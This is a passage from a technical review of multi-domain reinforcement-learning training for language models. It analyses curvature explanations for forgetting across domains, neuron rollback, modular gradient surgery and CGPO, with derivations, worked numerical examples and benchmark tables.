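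This pattern fits some of the transfer results. Training on code alone raised math by 16.4 points, more than the 12.1 from training on QA alone. But the pattern differs from TAC's result, where math and code had the most negative cosine of any pair. TAC measured gradients during mixed training, in other models and only in their last four layers. These edits began at the original model, where training on one domain has more room to improve another.

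Yang, Ding and Xiong conclude that the direction of edits on shared routes determines whether later training helps or harms an earlier domain. The depth pattern alone doesn't establish that. The edits in this comparison also started from the original model, where QA training improved math despite the opposition in layers 3 to 6. A more specific test would undo the QA stage's edit in layers 3 to 6 and, separately, in layers 14 to 21. If their conclusion is right, undoing the edit in layers 3 to 6 should restore more math accuracy than undoing it in layers 14 to 21.

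### How an edit at a right angle can do harm

A cosine of zero rules out a first-order effect but leaves the effect of curvature. Let $\theta$ be the weights after the math stage and $\delta$ the weight edit from the QA stage. On the straight line from $\theta$ to $\theta + \delta$, write the math loss as

$$\phi(s) = L_M(\theta + s\delta), \qquad 0 \le s \le 1.$$

Its slope at the start is $-\langle g_M, \delta\rangle$, where $g_M$ is the math domain gradient. Its second derivative is $\delta^\top H_M(\theta+s\delta)\,\delta$, where $H_M$ is the Hessian of the math loss. Integrating twice gives

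$$L_M(\theta+\delta)-L_M(\theta) = -\langle g_M,\delta\rangle + \frac{1}{2}\,\delta^\top \bar H_M\,\delta, \qquad \bar H_M = 2\int_0^1 (1-s)\,H_M(\theta+s\delta)\,ds.$$

The first term is the first-order prediction from the start of the report. The second is the curvature term, which uses an average of the Hessian along the line, weighted toward the line's start. The equation is exact for a smooth loss.

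In the earlier example with two weights, a math step of (0.3, 0.4) left the logic loss unchanged to first order. Suppose every domain's loss has a curvature of 10 in every direction. The step has length 0.5, so the curvature term is ½ × 10 × 0.5² = 1.25 for each domain.

| Domain | Cosine with math | First-order change in loss | Curvature term | Total change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math | 1 | −2.5 | +1.25 | −1.25 |
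| Code | 0.96 | −2.4 | +1.25 | −1.15 |
| Logic | 0 | 0 | +1.25 | +1.25 |

The logic loss rises by 1.25 even though the gradients are exactly orthogonal. Halving the step would halve the first-order changes but reduce the curvature term to a quarter, or about 0.31. Curvature therefore matters more over a whole stage of training than in a single small step.

It also matters more once a domain has finished training. Yang, Ding and Xiong assume that the math gradient is close to zero at the end of the math stage, so the first-order term is small whatever direction the QA edit takes. A gradient cosine is also hard to interpret at that point, because dividing by the length of a tiny math gradient can produce an ordinary-looking cosine even when the gradient is mostly noise.

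The curvature need not be the same in every direction. Suppose logic training is complete, so the logic gradient is (0, 0), and the logic loss has a curvature of 30 along the first weight and 2 along the second. The math step now raises the logic loss by

$$\frac{1}{2}\left(30 \times 0.3^2 + 2 \times 0.4^2\right) = 1.51.$$

Undoing the change to the first weight leaves a rise of only 0.16, even though the second weight moved farther. To first order, it also keeps 1.6 of the predicted 2.5 reduction in math loss. If real networks behave like this, a small part of an edit could cause most of the damage, and researchers could repair that part without losing everything the model learned in the later stage.

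A real edit has an extra complication. If $v$ is the part that researchers undo and $r$ is the part they keep, then

$$\delta^\top \bar H_M\,\delta = v^\top \bar H_M\,v + 2\,v^\top \bar H_M\,r + r^\top \bar H_M\,r.$$

The middle term describes the interaction between the kept part and $v$. If it is negative, one was offsetting some of the harm from the other, so undoing $v$ helps less than its own curvature term would indicate.

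The first version of the paper, from June 2026, concluded that the damage is mainly a curvature effect confined to a small set of directions that both domains use. The October version presents curvature only as a possible explanation that holds under stated conditions, and notes that accuracy results alone can't show where the remaining damage lies or how much of it comes from curvature.

### Recovering math by retraining

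If a few directions of high curvature account for most of the damage, a small amount of further math training should repair it quickly. Near a minimum with curvature $\mu$ along some direction, a displacement of $x$ produces a loss gradient of $\mu x$. A plain gradient step of size $\alpha$ therefore changes the displacement to

$$x - \alpha\mu x = (1-\alpha\mu)\,x.$$

Each step multiplies a weight's displacement by a constant factor, which is smaller where the curvature is higher. In the example, one logic step with $\alpha$ = 0.02 reduces the first weight's displacement from 0.3 to 0.12 and the second's only from 0.4 to 0.384. This cuts the increase in logic loss by about three quarters, from 1.51 to 0.36, while keeping almost all of the second weight's change.

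Yang, Ding and Xiong prove a similar result for a set of harmful directions. The displacement shrinks geometrically, down to a limit that depends on how close math training came to a minimum and how strongly other directions affect the harmful ones. The proof assumes positive curvature in all the harmful directions and plain gradient descent rather than Adam.

Retraining on math after the writing stage raised the math score from 57.66 to 66.04, recovering about 95% of the loss. Most of the improvement came early. The writing score fell by 0.6 points, and the code and QA scores rose slightly.

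However, the retraining was not especially short compared with the original math stage. The researchers selected the checkpoint at step 135 of retraining and step 180 of the math stage. Math improved by about 0.062 points per step in retraining and 0.038 in the original stage. The model recovered math faster than it had first learned it, but under many explanations of the damage, more math training could be expected to improve math.

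The small side effects are more informative because they show that the model could regain its math accuracy while keeping most of what it had learned from QA and writing. The two later stages therefore didn't require the loss in math. Retraining on all the domains for 150 steps reached 63.54 in math and an average of 65.82, compared with an average of 66.39 for retraining on math alone. Joint training averaged 65.62, and CGPO, a mixed-training method that tries to bring gradients into agreement, averaged 65.30. Differences of less than a point between single runs aren't enough to rank the methods reliably.

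When the researchers retrained on code after the math stage, code improved early while math changed only modestly, but math declined more visibly with longer training. This fits the derivation, in which a curvature term grows with the square of the distance moved. It also fits many other explanations in which more specialized training gradually displaces another skill.

### Undoing part of the QA edit

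Retraining changes the weights in new ways, so we can't use it to tell which part of the QA edit caused the loss. Yang, Ding and Xiong therefore tried a more direct intervention without further training. After the model's QA stage, they reset the weights of selected neurons to their values from before the stage. They call this a *rollback*.

To choose the neurons, they multiplied three scores:

- activity, which is high if the neuron is among the more active ones in both math and QA;
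- edit size, which is high if the QA stage changed the neuron's weights a lot;
- conflict, which is high if the neuron's math and QA edits point in opposite directions, and zero if they don't conflict.

The first test undid the QA edit on a small set of MLP neurons, with a budget of 1.3%. The full QA-stage loss of 6.59 points counts as 100%. For the selectors with one or two scores, the table shows results with the same number of neurons in each layer as the full selector.

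| How the neurons were chosen | Math score | Share of loss recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No rollback | 59.90 | 0% |
| At random | 59.49 | −6.3% |
| Activity × edit size × conflict | 61.25 | 20.4% |
| Edit size × conflict | 61.11 | 18.3% |
| Activity × conflict | 60.55 | 9.9% |
| Activity × edit size | 60.53 | 9.6% |
| Activity only | 61.25 | 20.4% |
| Edit size only | 60.76 | 13.1% |
| Conflict only | 60.74 | 12.7% |

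The full selector recovered 1.35 points, while the random rollback lost 0.41. The QA score fell by only 0.06. These results are the study's best evidence that the damage is unevenly spread through the edit, because the intervention changes only the selected weights.

This result is weaker evidence that conflict identifies the harmful neurons. Selecting neurons by activity alone worked just as well as the full selector when it used the full selector's allocation across layers. That allocation already depends on conflict, so the researchers also tested one based only on activity. Recovery then fell to 16.6%, a difference of about a quarter of a point in math accuracy. The drop could easily be chance, since the random rollback moved the score by 0.41.

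The combinations don't follow a clear pattern either. Activity alone recovered more than activity combined with either edit size or conflict. If each score carried separate, useful information, adding one should usually help. Several sets of neurons may work about equally well, as Yang, Ding and Xiong suggest, or the test may be too noisy to tell them apart.

With the conflict score included, the selector took more neurons from the early and late layers and fewer from the middle. This roughly fits the earlier comparison of edit directions, in which math and QA edits were opposed in layers 3 to 6 and aligned in layers 14 to 21. But both patterns come from the same kind of measurement, so their agreement isn't independent confirmation that the early layers cause the damage.

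A larger rollback included parts of the attention blocks, which the researchers scored by edit size and conflict alone. With a budget of 9.8%, it recovered 57.4% of the loss, about 3.8 points. There is no random control for accuracy at this budget, which matters because a complete rollback would recover all of the loss by definition, and any large partial rollback should recover some of it.

The best control would match both the number of neurons and the amount of change undone. Neurons selected for large edits account for a larger share of the QA edit than the same number of random neurons, so some of their advantage may come just from moving the model farther back toward the math checkpoint.

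The drop in QA should also be compared with the gain from the QA stage, which was only 1.81 points. A rollback can lower QA only slightly in absolute terms and still undo a good part of that gain. In the paper's first version, the largest rollback recovered 4.85 points of math, or 73.6% of the loss, and lowered QA by 0.45 points, a quarter of what the stage had gained. The math recovery outweighed the QA loss, but the two effects were not fully separable.

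### Measuring the curvature

Yang, Ding and Xiong also checked whether the math loss curves more sharply along the part of the edit that the 9.8% rollback undoes. They moved the weights a tiny distance forward and backward along this direction $v$ and measured how much the gradient of the math loss changed:

$$\kappa(v) \approx \frac{v^\top\left[\nabla L_M(\theta+hv)-\nabla L_M(\theta-hv)\right]}{2h\,\|v\|^2}.$$

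Here $h$ sets the distance, and $\kappa$ is the curvature along $v$, independent of the length of $v$. The researchers computed both gradients from the same answers and rewards, so new sampling noise couldn't cause the difference between them. For comparison, they measured the curvature along two random directions matched to the selected one.

At the checkpoint after the math stage, curvature along the selected direction was 4.5 and 7.4 times as high as along the two random directions. With a smaller change to the weights, the ratios were 4.0 and 5.1. Math was more sensitive to this part of the QA edit than to the random changes, as the account predicts.

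The absolute values are less reliable than the ratios. Reducing the movement from 0.001 to 0.0003 halved the measured curvature, from 0.0032 to 0.0016. If the loss were close to quadratic over this distance, the two values should have been nearly equal. The values also don't convert directly into lost accuracy, because GRPO rescales rewards and averages over the tokens of an answer. The probes therefore don't show that curvature is large enough to account for the 6.6-point drop.

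The researchers repeated the measurements at steps 150, 300 and 450 of QA training, and some of the later readings were negative. Where curvature is negative, moving in either direction lowers the loss to second order, so the curvature term no longer predicts harm. The proof about retraining also assumes positive curvature along the harmful directions throughout the region that retraining crosses. We therefore can't assume that the positive curvature at the math checkpoint persists through the QA stage. The negative readings don't disprove the account, though, because they cover only a few directions and may be noisy.

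The exact formula for the loss depends on the average curvature between the two checkpoints, with the most weight near the start. The positive reading after the math stage is therefore relevant, but it doesn't determine the total by itself. Measuring the first-order term, and the curvature at many points on the straight line between the checkpoints, would show whether the two add up to the observed rise in math loss. *One Step, One Lead* (2026), a study of GRPO on four domains with Qwen3-4B, also suggests that local curvature is only a limited explanation. In that study, including more of the model's weights in a local approximation added little information compared with following the checkpoints that training produced.

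## Correcting conflicts module by module: math and chat

If conflicting gradients in a few modules make domains interfere with each other, removing the conflict in those modules should help a model learn all the domains. Cai and colleagues based a training method, *modular gradient surgery* (MGS), on this idea. At every training step, MGS checks each module for conflicting gradients and changes any it finds before the weight update.

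The study covers math, open-ended chat and instruction following, so it offers only indirect evidence about math, code and logic. Math is the only reasoning domain and the only one with a right-or-wrong reward. A reward model scores the chat answers, including answers to coding requests. For instruction following, a program checks constraints such as "do not use commas", and the reward is the fraction of them that the answer meets.

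### What goes wrong without surgery

Cai and colleagues trained Qwen-2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with a variant of GRPO, using 64 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt. They first measured how much math and chat training interfere with each other in Qwen. Each run below made two passes over each domain's prompts. The math score averages three tests, and the chat score averages three ratings by other language models.

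| Training | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Math only | 61.3 | 3.3 |
| Chat only | 54.8 | 47.9 |
| Math, then chat | 60.0 | 38.3 |
| Chat, then math | 60.4 | 41.0 |
| Math and chat mixed in every batch | 58.9 | 38.0 |

Adding math training lowers chat scores by seven to ten points, while adding chat training lowers math scores by at most 2.4.

Cai and colleagues attribute the results of the staged runs to changes in the model's *entropy*, the variety in its choice of next token, rather than to opposed gradients. Math training lowers entropy and chat training raises it. A model that starts with math therefore tries a narrower range of answers when it moves on to chat, and has less to learn from.

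The proposed explanation for the mixed runs' results lies in the gradients. On Llama, the cosine between the math and chat gradients was often negative during training, and the gradients also differed in length. On Qwen, cosines computed separately for each module followed different patterns, and conflicts appeared at various stages of training.

Some of these negative values may just be noise. An evenly mixed batch of 64 prompts has only about 32 from each domain, and the paper reports no split-half cosines.

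### How gradient surgery works

The correction itself comes from Yu and colleagues' *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, which applied it to the whole gradient at once. The method is usually called PCGrad. If the inner product of two domain gradients is negative, each gradient loses its component along the other:

$$g_A' = g_A - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_B\|^2}\,g_B, \qquad g_B' = g_B - \frac{\langle g_A, g_B\rangle}{\|g_A\|^2}\,g_A.$$

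The new gradient $g_A'$ is orthogonal to $g_B$, and $g_B'$ is orthogonal to $g_A$. The optimizer then steps along $g_A' + g_B'$. If the inner product is zero or positive, the gradients stay unchanged.

Take a model with two weights, a math gradient of (3, 4) and a chat gradient of (2, −4). Their inner product is 6 − 16 = −10, and their squared lengths are 25 and 20. Surgery gives

$$g_{\text{math}}' = (3,4) + \frac{10}{20}(2,-4) = (4,2), \qquad g_{\text{chat}}' = (2,-4) + \frac{10}{25}(3,4) = (3.2,-2.4).$$

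The table compares the resulting update with the plain sum of the two gradients. The last two columns give the inner product of the update with each original gradient, which is the predicted fall in that domain's loss per unit of learning rate.

| Update | Value | Length | Math | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | (5, 0) | 5 | 15 | 10 |
| After surgery | (7.2, −0.4) | 7.2 | 20 | 16 |
| After surgery, shortened to length 5 | (4.99, −0.28) | 5 | 13.9 | 11.1 |

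Gradient surgery produces large apparent gains in both math and chat, nearly all of which come from a longer step, as the direction barely changes. With steps of equal length, surgery improves chat slightly more than the plain sum of the gradients does, and math slightly less.

Kurin, De Palma and colleagues (2022), in *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning*, prove that PCGrad is equivalent to giving the tasks new weights at every step. For two conflicting gradients with cosine $c$, the formulas above add up to

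$$g_A' + g_B' = \left(1 + |c|\,\frac{\|g_B\|}{\|g_A\|}\right) g_A + \left(1 + |c|\,\frac{\|g_A\|}{\|g_B\|}\right) g_B.$$

In the example, the weights are 1.4 for math and 1.5 for chat. When the two gradients are equally long, both get the same weight, so surgery lengthens the update without changing its direction. Otherwise, the shorter gradient gets the larger weight. With a cosine of −0.1 and one gradient five times as long as the other, the short gradient's weight is 1.5 and the long one's is 1.02. With two domains, surgery therefore partly corrects for unequal gradient lengths, but only when the gradients conflict.

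### One module at a time

MGS treats every module as if it were a separate model. The procedure for one training step is:

1. Compute each domain's gradient on its own part of the batch, without changing the weights.
2. For each domain, go through the other domains in random order. In every module, take the inner product of the domain's gradient with the other domain's original gradient.
3. Where the inner product is negative, subtract the component along the other gradient in that module only.
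4. Add up the domains' corrected gradients and give the result to the optimizer.

With three or more domains, the order can matter, because removing a conflict with one domain may create a new conflict with another.

The math and logic gradients from the start of the report, (3, 4) and (4, −3), have an inner product of zero, so surgery on the whole model doesn't change them. But if MGS treats each weight as its own module, the gradients conflict in the second module. A module with a single weight has only one direction, so removing the conflict removes both gradients there, and the update changes from (7, 1) to (7, 0). The predicted gain rises from 25 to 28 for logic but falls from 25 to 21 for math, so even to first order, surgery can help one domain while making the other improve less.

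Whole-model surgery uses one pair of weights everywhere, while MGS uses a different pair in each module with a conflict and leaves the gradients in the other modules unchanged. Cai and colleagues argue that whole-model surgery is too conservative. On their project page, they write that a conflict in one module leads to a projection of the entire gradient, which "stalls learning across the whole system". The formula for two domains does not support this. Whole-model surgery gives both gradients a weight of at least 1 in every module, so the update gets larger where the domains agree.

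The projections add little computation, taking about 163 seconds in a run of about 30 hours. MGS needs to store a full gradient for every domain, but standard parallel training divides that memory among the GPUs.

### Results on two and three domains

In the main comparison, Cai and colleagues trained models on an even mix of math and chat and tested them on 11 benchmarks, including two for instruction following and three for general knowledge and logic puzzles, which the training did not target. The last column averages all 11.

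| Model | Method | Math | Chat | Instructions | General | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | Plain mixing | 34.1 | 23.4 | 20.7 | 23.7 | 25.9 |
| Llama | Whole-model surgery | 37.3 | 28.5 | 22.9 | 29.4 | 30.1 |
| Llama | MGS | 33.5 | 32.8 | 23.0 | 29.3 | 30.2 |
| Qwen | Plain mixing | 58.9 | 38.0 | 22.1 | 36.5 | 40.4 |
| Qwen | Whole-model surgery | 58.7 | 49.4 | 25.6 | 36.8 | 44.2 |
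| Qwen | MGS | 60.0 | 50.6 | 28.2 | 35.3 | 44.9 |

MGS beat plain mixing by 4.3 points on Llama and 4.5 on Qwen. Whole-model surgery trailed MGS by only 0.1 points on Llama and 0.7 on Qwen, so these runs give little reason to think that the location of a conflict matters.

MGS improved scores mostly outside math. In math, it lost 0.6 points on Llama and gained 1.1 on Qwen. Two thirds of the gain on Qwen comes from one chat benchmark, AlpacaEval 2, which measures how often a judge model rates the model's answer above GPT-4's. That score rose from 26.2 with plain mixing to 59.3 with MGS. Without AlpacaEval 2, the average gain on Qwen would be 1.7 points instead of 4.5.

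The low AlpacaEval score for plain mixing is odd. On WildBench, another comparison with GPT-4, the same model scored 47.1, while a model trained only on chat scored 44.7. On creative writing, the two were within a point of each other. If math gradients had damaged chat ability in general, all three scores should have dropped. Mixing may instead have changed something that matters on AlpacaEval, such as the style of the answers.

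Adding instruction following as a third training domain gives better evidence for working module by module:

| Model | Plain mixing | Whole-model surgery | MGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 27.3 | 30.3 | 32.6 |
| Qwen | 44.6 | 43.0 | 45.0 |

MGS beat whole-model surgery by about two points on both models, although the separate domain scores on Qwen imply an average of 43.6 for whole-model surgery, which would make the gap 1.4. On Llama, most of the lead comes from chat, where MGS scored 30.5 against 24.2, and from the general tests.

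On Qwen, though, MGS was only 0.4 points better than plain mixing, because plain mixing had improved so much. Adding instruction-following prompts to the batch raised plain mixing's chat score from 38.0 to 49.3 without any surgery, nearly as much as MGS had raised it in the two-domain run. The same change did not help on Llama, where plain mixing's chat score fell slightly, from 23.4 to 22.9.

None of these scores comes with a measure of variation across repeated training runs. In an experiment with twice as many steps, MGS continued to improve, with a further relative gain of about 3% in math.

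### Which modules matter

Cai and colleagues also left some modules out of the surgery. Those modules continued to train, but on the plain sum of the gradients.

Leaving the MLP blocks out of the correction lowered the chat score, and leaving out the attention blocks lowered both chat and math. Both scores fell most when the correction left out the *LayerNorm* modules, which rescale the activity passing between blocks and contain the fewest weights of the three types. Cai and colleagues suggest that conflicts in LayerNorm are significant and have an especially visible effect on the model's behavior.

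There is reason to doubt that. LayerNorm modules hold only about 200,000 of Qwen-2.5-7B's 7.6 billion weights. At the learning rate in these runs, one millionth, an optimizer like Adam could move each weight by at most about 0.0005 over 480 steps. LayerNorm weights are typically of order 1, so they would change by a small fraction of a percent, with or without surgery. It would be surprising if so small a difference directly caused a large loss of skill. A small change early in training may instead have led the model to sample different answers, after which the two runs drifted apart. Repeating the runs with other random seeds would show how much of the drop is due to chance.

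In another test, Cai and colleagues applied surgery only to the modules with the largest gradients, ranked by the larger of each module's two domain gradients. Applying it to the top 10% gave results similar to leaving out one type of module. Applying it to the top 1% improved chat but left math only marginally better than in the untrained model. They infer that chat depends mainly on a few modules with large gradients, while math depends on coordinating gradients across many more.

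The result doesn't fully support that inference. Plain mixing, which uses no surgery, reached 58.9 in math on Qwen. If surgery on 1% of the modules really leaves math near its starting level, it did worse than plain mixing. A lack of coordination in the other 99% can't explain this, since plain mixing lacks it too. Either surgery on those few modules harmed math, perhaps by shifting them toward chat, or the run went badly for some other reason. A control with surgery on the same number of randomly chosen modules would help separate these explanations.

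### A comparison on other models

*One Step, One Lead* tests MGS as a baseline on four domains, this time including code. Each domain had 7,500 prompts, and training made 15 passes over them, far more than in Cai and colleagues' runs. One of the two models, Qwen3-30B-A3B, is a *mixture of experts*, which uses about a tenth of its weights for each token. The table gives percentage scores and an average that weights each domain equally.

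| Model | Method | Math | Code | Instructions | Chat | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | Untrained | 53.1 | 33.1 | 21.0 | 63.9 | 42.8 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO | 56.3 | 26.0 | 20.7 | 69.0 | 43.0 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | GRPO with KL penalty | 55.4 | 25.4 | 19.0 | 72.7 | 43.1 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | MGS | 57.6 | 38.6 | 20.0 | 66.3 | 45.6 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Untrained | 13.2 | 17.5 | 14.3 | 44.7 | 22.4 |
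| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO | 29.1 | 21.2 | 27.3 | 62.8 | 35.1 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | GRPO with KL penalty | 27.5 | 22.5 | 30.0 | 68.0 | 37.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | MGS | 29.5 | 8.8 | 28.3 | 64.0 | 32.7 |

Overall, MGS scored 2.6 points higher than plain GRPO on the larger model and 2.4 points lower on the smaller one. Both results depend on code, where MGS was 12.6 points ahead on the larger model and 12.4 points behind on the smaller one. The smaller model's code score with MGS was half that of the untrained model. Without code, both rankings reverse, with MGS 0.7 points behind on the larger model and 0.9 points ahead on the smaller one.

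The larger model's results fit the idea that MGS protects a domain from interference, since GRPO lowered its code score by seven points and MGS raised it by more than five. The smaller model's results count against it, because GRPO had improved the code score, leaving little visible damage for MGS to repair, and the score collapsed with MGS. One result per model is too few to tell which is typical.

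In math, MGS scored 1.2 points higher than GRPO on the larger model and 0.4 points higher on the smaller one. Together with the small, mixed changes in Cai and colleagues' two-domain runs, these results suggest that gradient surgery has little effect on math performance.

### Does a gain from surgery mean that conflict did the harm?

Gradient surgery changes other things besides conflict, and any of them could improve the model. An improvement after surgery therefore doesn't prove that conflict was limiting the model's performance.

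One difference is step size. Surgery lengthened the update in the two-weight example, and it does so for any weak conflict unless one gradient is far longer than the other. Adam would cancel a constant increase in length, but it would not fully cancel one that varies with the measured conflict. Cai and colleagues used the same learning rate for MGS and plain mixing, so they did not test whether a different rate would improve plain mixing.

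Earlier work on training one network for several tasks suggests that check matters. Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022), in *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, found that trying only three widely spaced learning rates introduced six to seven times as much variation in the results as changing the random seed. A new method can easily appear better than a less carefully tuned baseline.

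Surgery also rebalances the domains, since it gives more weight to the one with the shorter gradient. Xin and colleagues tested whether this rebalancing could explain the benefits of PCGrad and similar methods. They trained translation models from English into pairs of languages, such as French and Chinese, and varied the share of French examples from 10% to 90%. The results traced a curve of the best available trade-offs between the two languages. PCGrad and the other methods only reached points on that curve, so a fixed mix of examples could match them. PCGrad's task weights also barely changed in most runs, so it acted much like a fixed weighting.

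Cai and colleagues' experiments include two partial controls for rebalancing. One is a baseline that normalizes advantages within each domain, so that neither domain's are much larger than the other's. On Qwen, it averaged 41.9, about a third of the way from plain mixing to MGS. This suggests that part of the benefit comes from rebalancing, though equal advantages do not guarantee equal gradients.

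They also varied the share of math in the mix. Even with 90% math, the model did worse on math than one trained on math alone, so they conclude that changing the proportions can't remove the interference. But MGS also did worse than math-only training on Qwen, scoring 60.0 in math against 61.3. It would be fairer to test whether any fixed mix, with a well-chosen learning rate, does as well as MGS in both domains.

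A third possibility is *regularization*, limiting how closely a model fits its training data so that it does better on new data. Kurin and colleagues argue that PCGrad and several related methods work this way. On a task of recognizing 40 attributes in photos of faces, these methods delayed overfitting much as an ordinary penalty on large weights did. Plain training matched them when it was stopped earlier.

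Kurin and colleagues also ran reinforcement-learning experiments on sets of 10 and 50 tasks for a simulated robot arm. Earlier papers had reported that PCGrad beat summing the losses on these tasks. When they stabilized the summed-loss version with standard techniques, such as better reward normalization and a larger store of past experience, PCGrad's advantage was no longer statistically significant. With 50 tasks, a summed-loss run took about 15 hours and a PCGrad run took more than a week. A later paper, *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale* (2023), likewise notes that equal fixed weights often do as well as methods that adjust the weights using gradients.

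None of these three papers tested surgery within separate modules or studied reinforcement learning on language models. But they show that gains from surgery have disappeared under better controls, including in a reinforcement-learning setting where researchers had specifically recommended surgery.

The KL penalty in *One Step, One Lead* is a rough control for regularization because it holds the model near its starting point. It beat both MGS and plain GRPO on the smaller model but made almost no difference on the larger one, so this kind of regularization can't explain why MGS did better there. It doesn't explain Cai and colleagues' results either, because their mixed runs used the same small penalty with and without surgery.

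A direct test of whether conflict is the cause would keep everything else about surgery the same. With two domains, MGS amounts to a pair of weights for every module at every step. Researchers could record these weights during an MGS run, then train a new model with each module's weights in shuffled order, so that the extra weight no longer coincides with the conflict. If the shuffled version does as well, the benefit comes from larger or better balanced updates. If it does no better than plain mixing, the timing of the conflicts matters, and the case that conflict itself caused the harm would be much stronger.

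## Training that pushes gradients into agreement: math, code, science and writing

Gradient surgery edits conflicting gradients at the model's current weights. Another approach is to steer the weights toward a region where the gradients conflict less. Liang, Yang and colleagues (2026) take this approach in *Boosting Multi-Domain Reasoning of LLMs via Curvature-Guided Policy Optimization*, with a training method called CGPO. They predict from a derivation that CGPO should raise the inner products between the domains' gradients, but they report no measured gradient cosines or inner products.

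### One step per domain

Joint training computes one gradient from a mixed batch and takes one step along it. CGPO takes a separate step for each domain:

1. The model answers 128 prompts from all the domains, eight times each, and the training code computes GRPO advantages from the rewards.
2. The code draws a mini-batch of 64 prompts and puts the domains in random order.
3. It computes the first domain's gradient and moves the weights along it. It then computes the second domain's gradient at the new weights, moves again, and continues through the list. Each gradient is scaled by the domain's share of the mini-batch.
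4. It multiplies the total change in the weights by a *mixing coefficient* α, which is 1.2 in the main runs. The weights therefore end up 20% farther from the start than the separate steps took them.

The idea comes from Newton's method, which corrects a gradient by multiplying it by the inverse of the Hessian. Computing that inverse is infeasible for a language model. Liang and colleagues estimate that even the standard approximations would need tens of gigabytes of extra memory per device for a model with seven billion weights.

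CGPO computes each domain's gradient at weights that the earlier domains have already updated. Curvature determines how much those updates change the gradient, so CGPO's steps depend on curvature even though it never computes a Hessian. The connection to Newton's method is loose, since it rests on an informal series expansion and CGPO's steps don't approximate Newton steps.

CGPO adds little training time because generating answers takes up most of each step. A step took 7.02 minutes instead of 6.72 on a 7-billion-parameter model, and 15.36 instead of 15.12 on a 72-billion-parameter one. CGPO also needs only one domain's gradient at a time. Liang and colleagues tried whole-model gradient surgery as a baseline, but it ran out of memory.

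### Why random order favors agreement

Let $g_A$ and $g_B$ be two domain gradients, and $H_A$ and $H_B$ the Hessians of the corresponding losses. A step on $A$ moves the weights by $\eta g_A$, which changes $B$'s gradient to

$$g_B(\theta + \eta g_A) \approx g_B - \eta H_B\, g_A.$$

A step on $B$ from there brings the total movement to

$$\delta_{A \to B} \approx \eta\,(g_A + g_B) - \eta^2 H_B\, g_A.$$

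In the opposite order, the last term is $-\eta^2 H_A\, g_B$. If both orders are equally likely, the average movement is

$$\mathbb{E}[\delta] \approx \eta\,(g_A + g_B) - \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(H_B\, g_A + H_A\, g_B\right) = \eta\,(g_A + g_B) + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla_\theta \langle g_A, g_B\rangle.$$

The last equality follows from the product rule, since the derivatives of $g_A$ and $g_B$ are $-H_A$ and $-H_B$. The first term is the ordinary joint step, and the second points in the direction that raises the inner product fastest. With more than two domains, every pair contributes a term like the second.

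Training does push the gradients toward agreement, but only weakly, and their inner product can still fall. In the earlier example, the math gradient (3, 4) and the logic gradient (4, −3) start out orthogonal. The table shows them after one update with a step size of 0.01 and a curvature of 10 in every direction.

| Update | Change in weights | New inner product | New cosine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One joint step | (0.070, 0.010) | −4.50 | −0.22 |
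| Math, then logic | (0.067, 0.006) | −4.30 | −0.21 |
| Logic, then math | (0.066, 0.013) | −4.30 | −0.21 |

The gradients come into conflict in all three cases because the ordinary part of the step lowers the inner product far more than the extra term raises it. On average, the extra term here only shortens the step by 5%, so a slightly lower learning rate would have had the same effect.

The derivation also concerns the gradients' inner product, not their cosine. With the angle fixed, the inner product increases if two gradients at an acute angle get longer, or if two opposed gradients get shorter (it becomes less negative). CGPO could therefore increase the inner product, as the formula predicts, without changing any angles.

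Liang and colleagues argue that joint training can't reproduce the effect. When they expand two consecutive joint steps, they find the same cross-domain products, along with terms in which a domain's curvature acts on its own gradient. They think these terms can partly cancel the useful ones. But they compare two joint steps with only one CGPO pass. Two passes would also produce such terms, since the second would start from weights already updated on every domain.

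A closer comparison would split the mini-batch into four chunks, each containing all four domains, and take a step on each chunk in turn. The same expansion then gives three quarters of CGPO's cross-domain term, along with the own-curvature terms. Three quarters of the predicted push toward agreement therefore comes from taking several small steps in a row, and separating the domains adds the remaining quarter.

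### Scores on seven benchmarks

Liang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct for one pass over about 20,000 problems: 6,250 in math, 4,740 in code, 3,591 in science and 6,000 in creative writing. They chose mostly easier math and code problems, because the full collection is hard for models of this size. Rules check the math answers and unit tests check the code. A small verifier model grades the science answers, and a 72-billion-parameter model compares each piece of writing with a reference.

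The benchmarks are two math tests, two sets of Python exercises, two sets of graduate-level science questions and one writing test. FAMO, the strongest baseline on the larger model, reweights the domains so that the slowest to improve catches up.

| Benchmark | 3B, joint | 3B, CGPO | 7B, joint | 7B, FAMO | 7B, CGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 64.50 | 64.20 | 76.00 | 75.65 | 75.55 |
| AMC 2023 | 39.38 | 39.71 | 56.25 | 55.63 | 59.38 |
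| HumanEval | 72.39 | 74.29 | 79.88 | 82.54 | 84.15 |
| MBPP | 59.40 | 60.80 | 68.60 | 68.80 | 72.00 |
| GPQA-diamond | 24.87 | 24.37 | 19.70 | 23.07 | 26.77 |
| SuperGPQA | 24.12 | 26.63 | 32.75 | 31.49 | 32.75 |
| WritingBench | 58.61 | 63.04 | 63.15 | 63.62 | 66.52 |
| Average | 49.04 | 50.42 | 56.62 | 57.26 | 59.59 |

The other two baselines change the order of the training data. Omni-Thinker trains on code, math, science and writing in that order, and averaged 49.13 on the smaller model and 56.75 on the larger one. Self-paced learning goes from easy problems to hard ones, and averaged 48.55 and 56.17.

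CGPO beat joint training by 1.4 points on the smaller model and 3.0 on the larger one, with gains in code and writing at both sizes. The largest gain, 7.1 points on GPQA-diamond, is less convincing because joint training scored below the roughly 25% expected from guessing among the test's four options, and CGPO scored barely above it. Without GPQA-diamond, CGPO's lead on the larger model is 2.3 points. Liang and colleagues do not report how much results vary across repeated training runs.

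### What else could explain the gain

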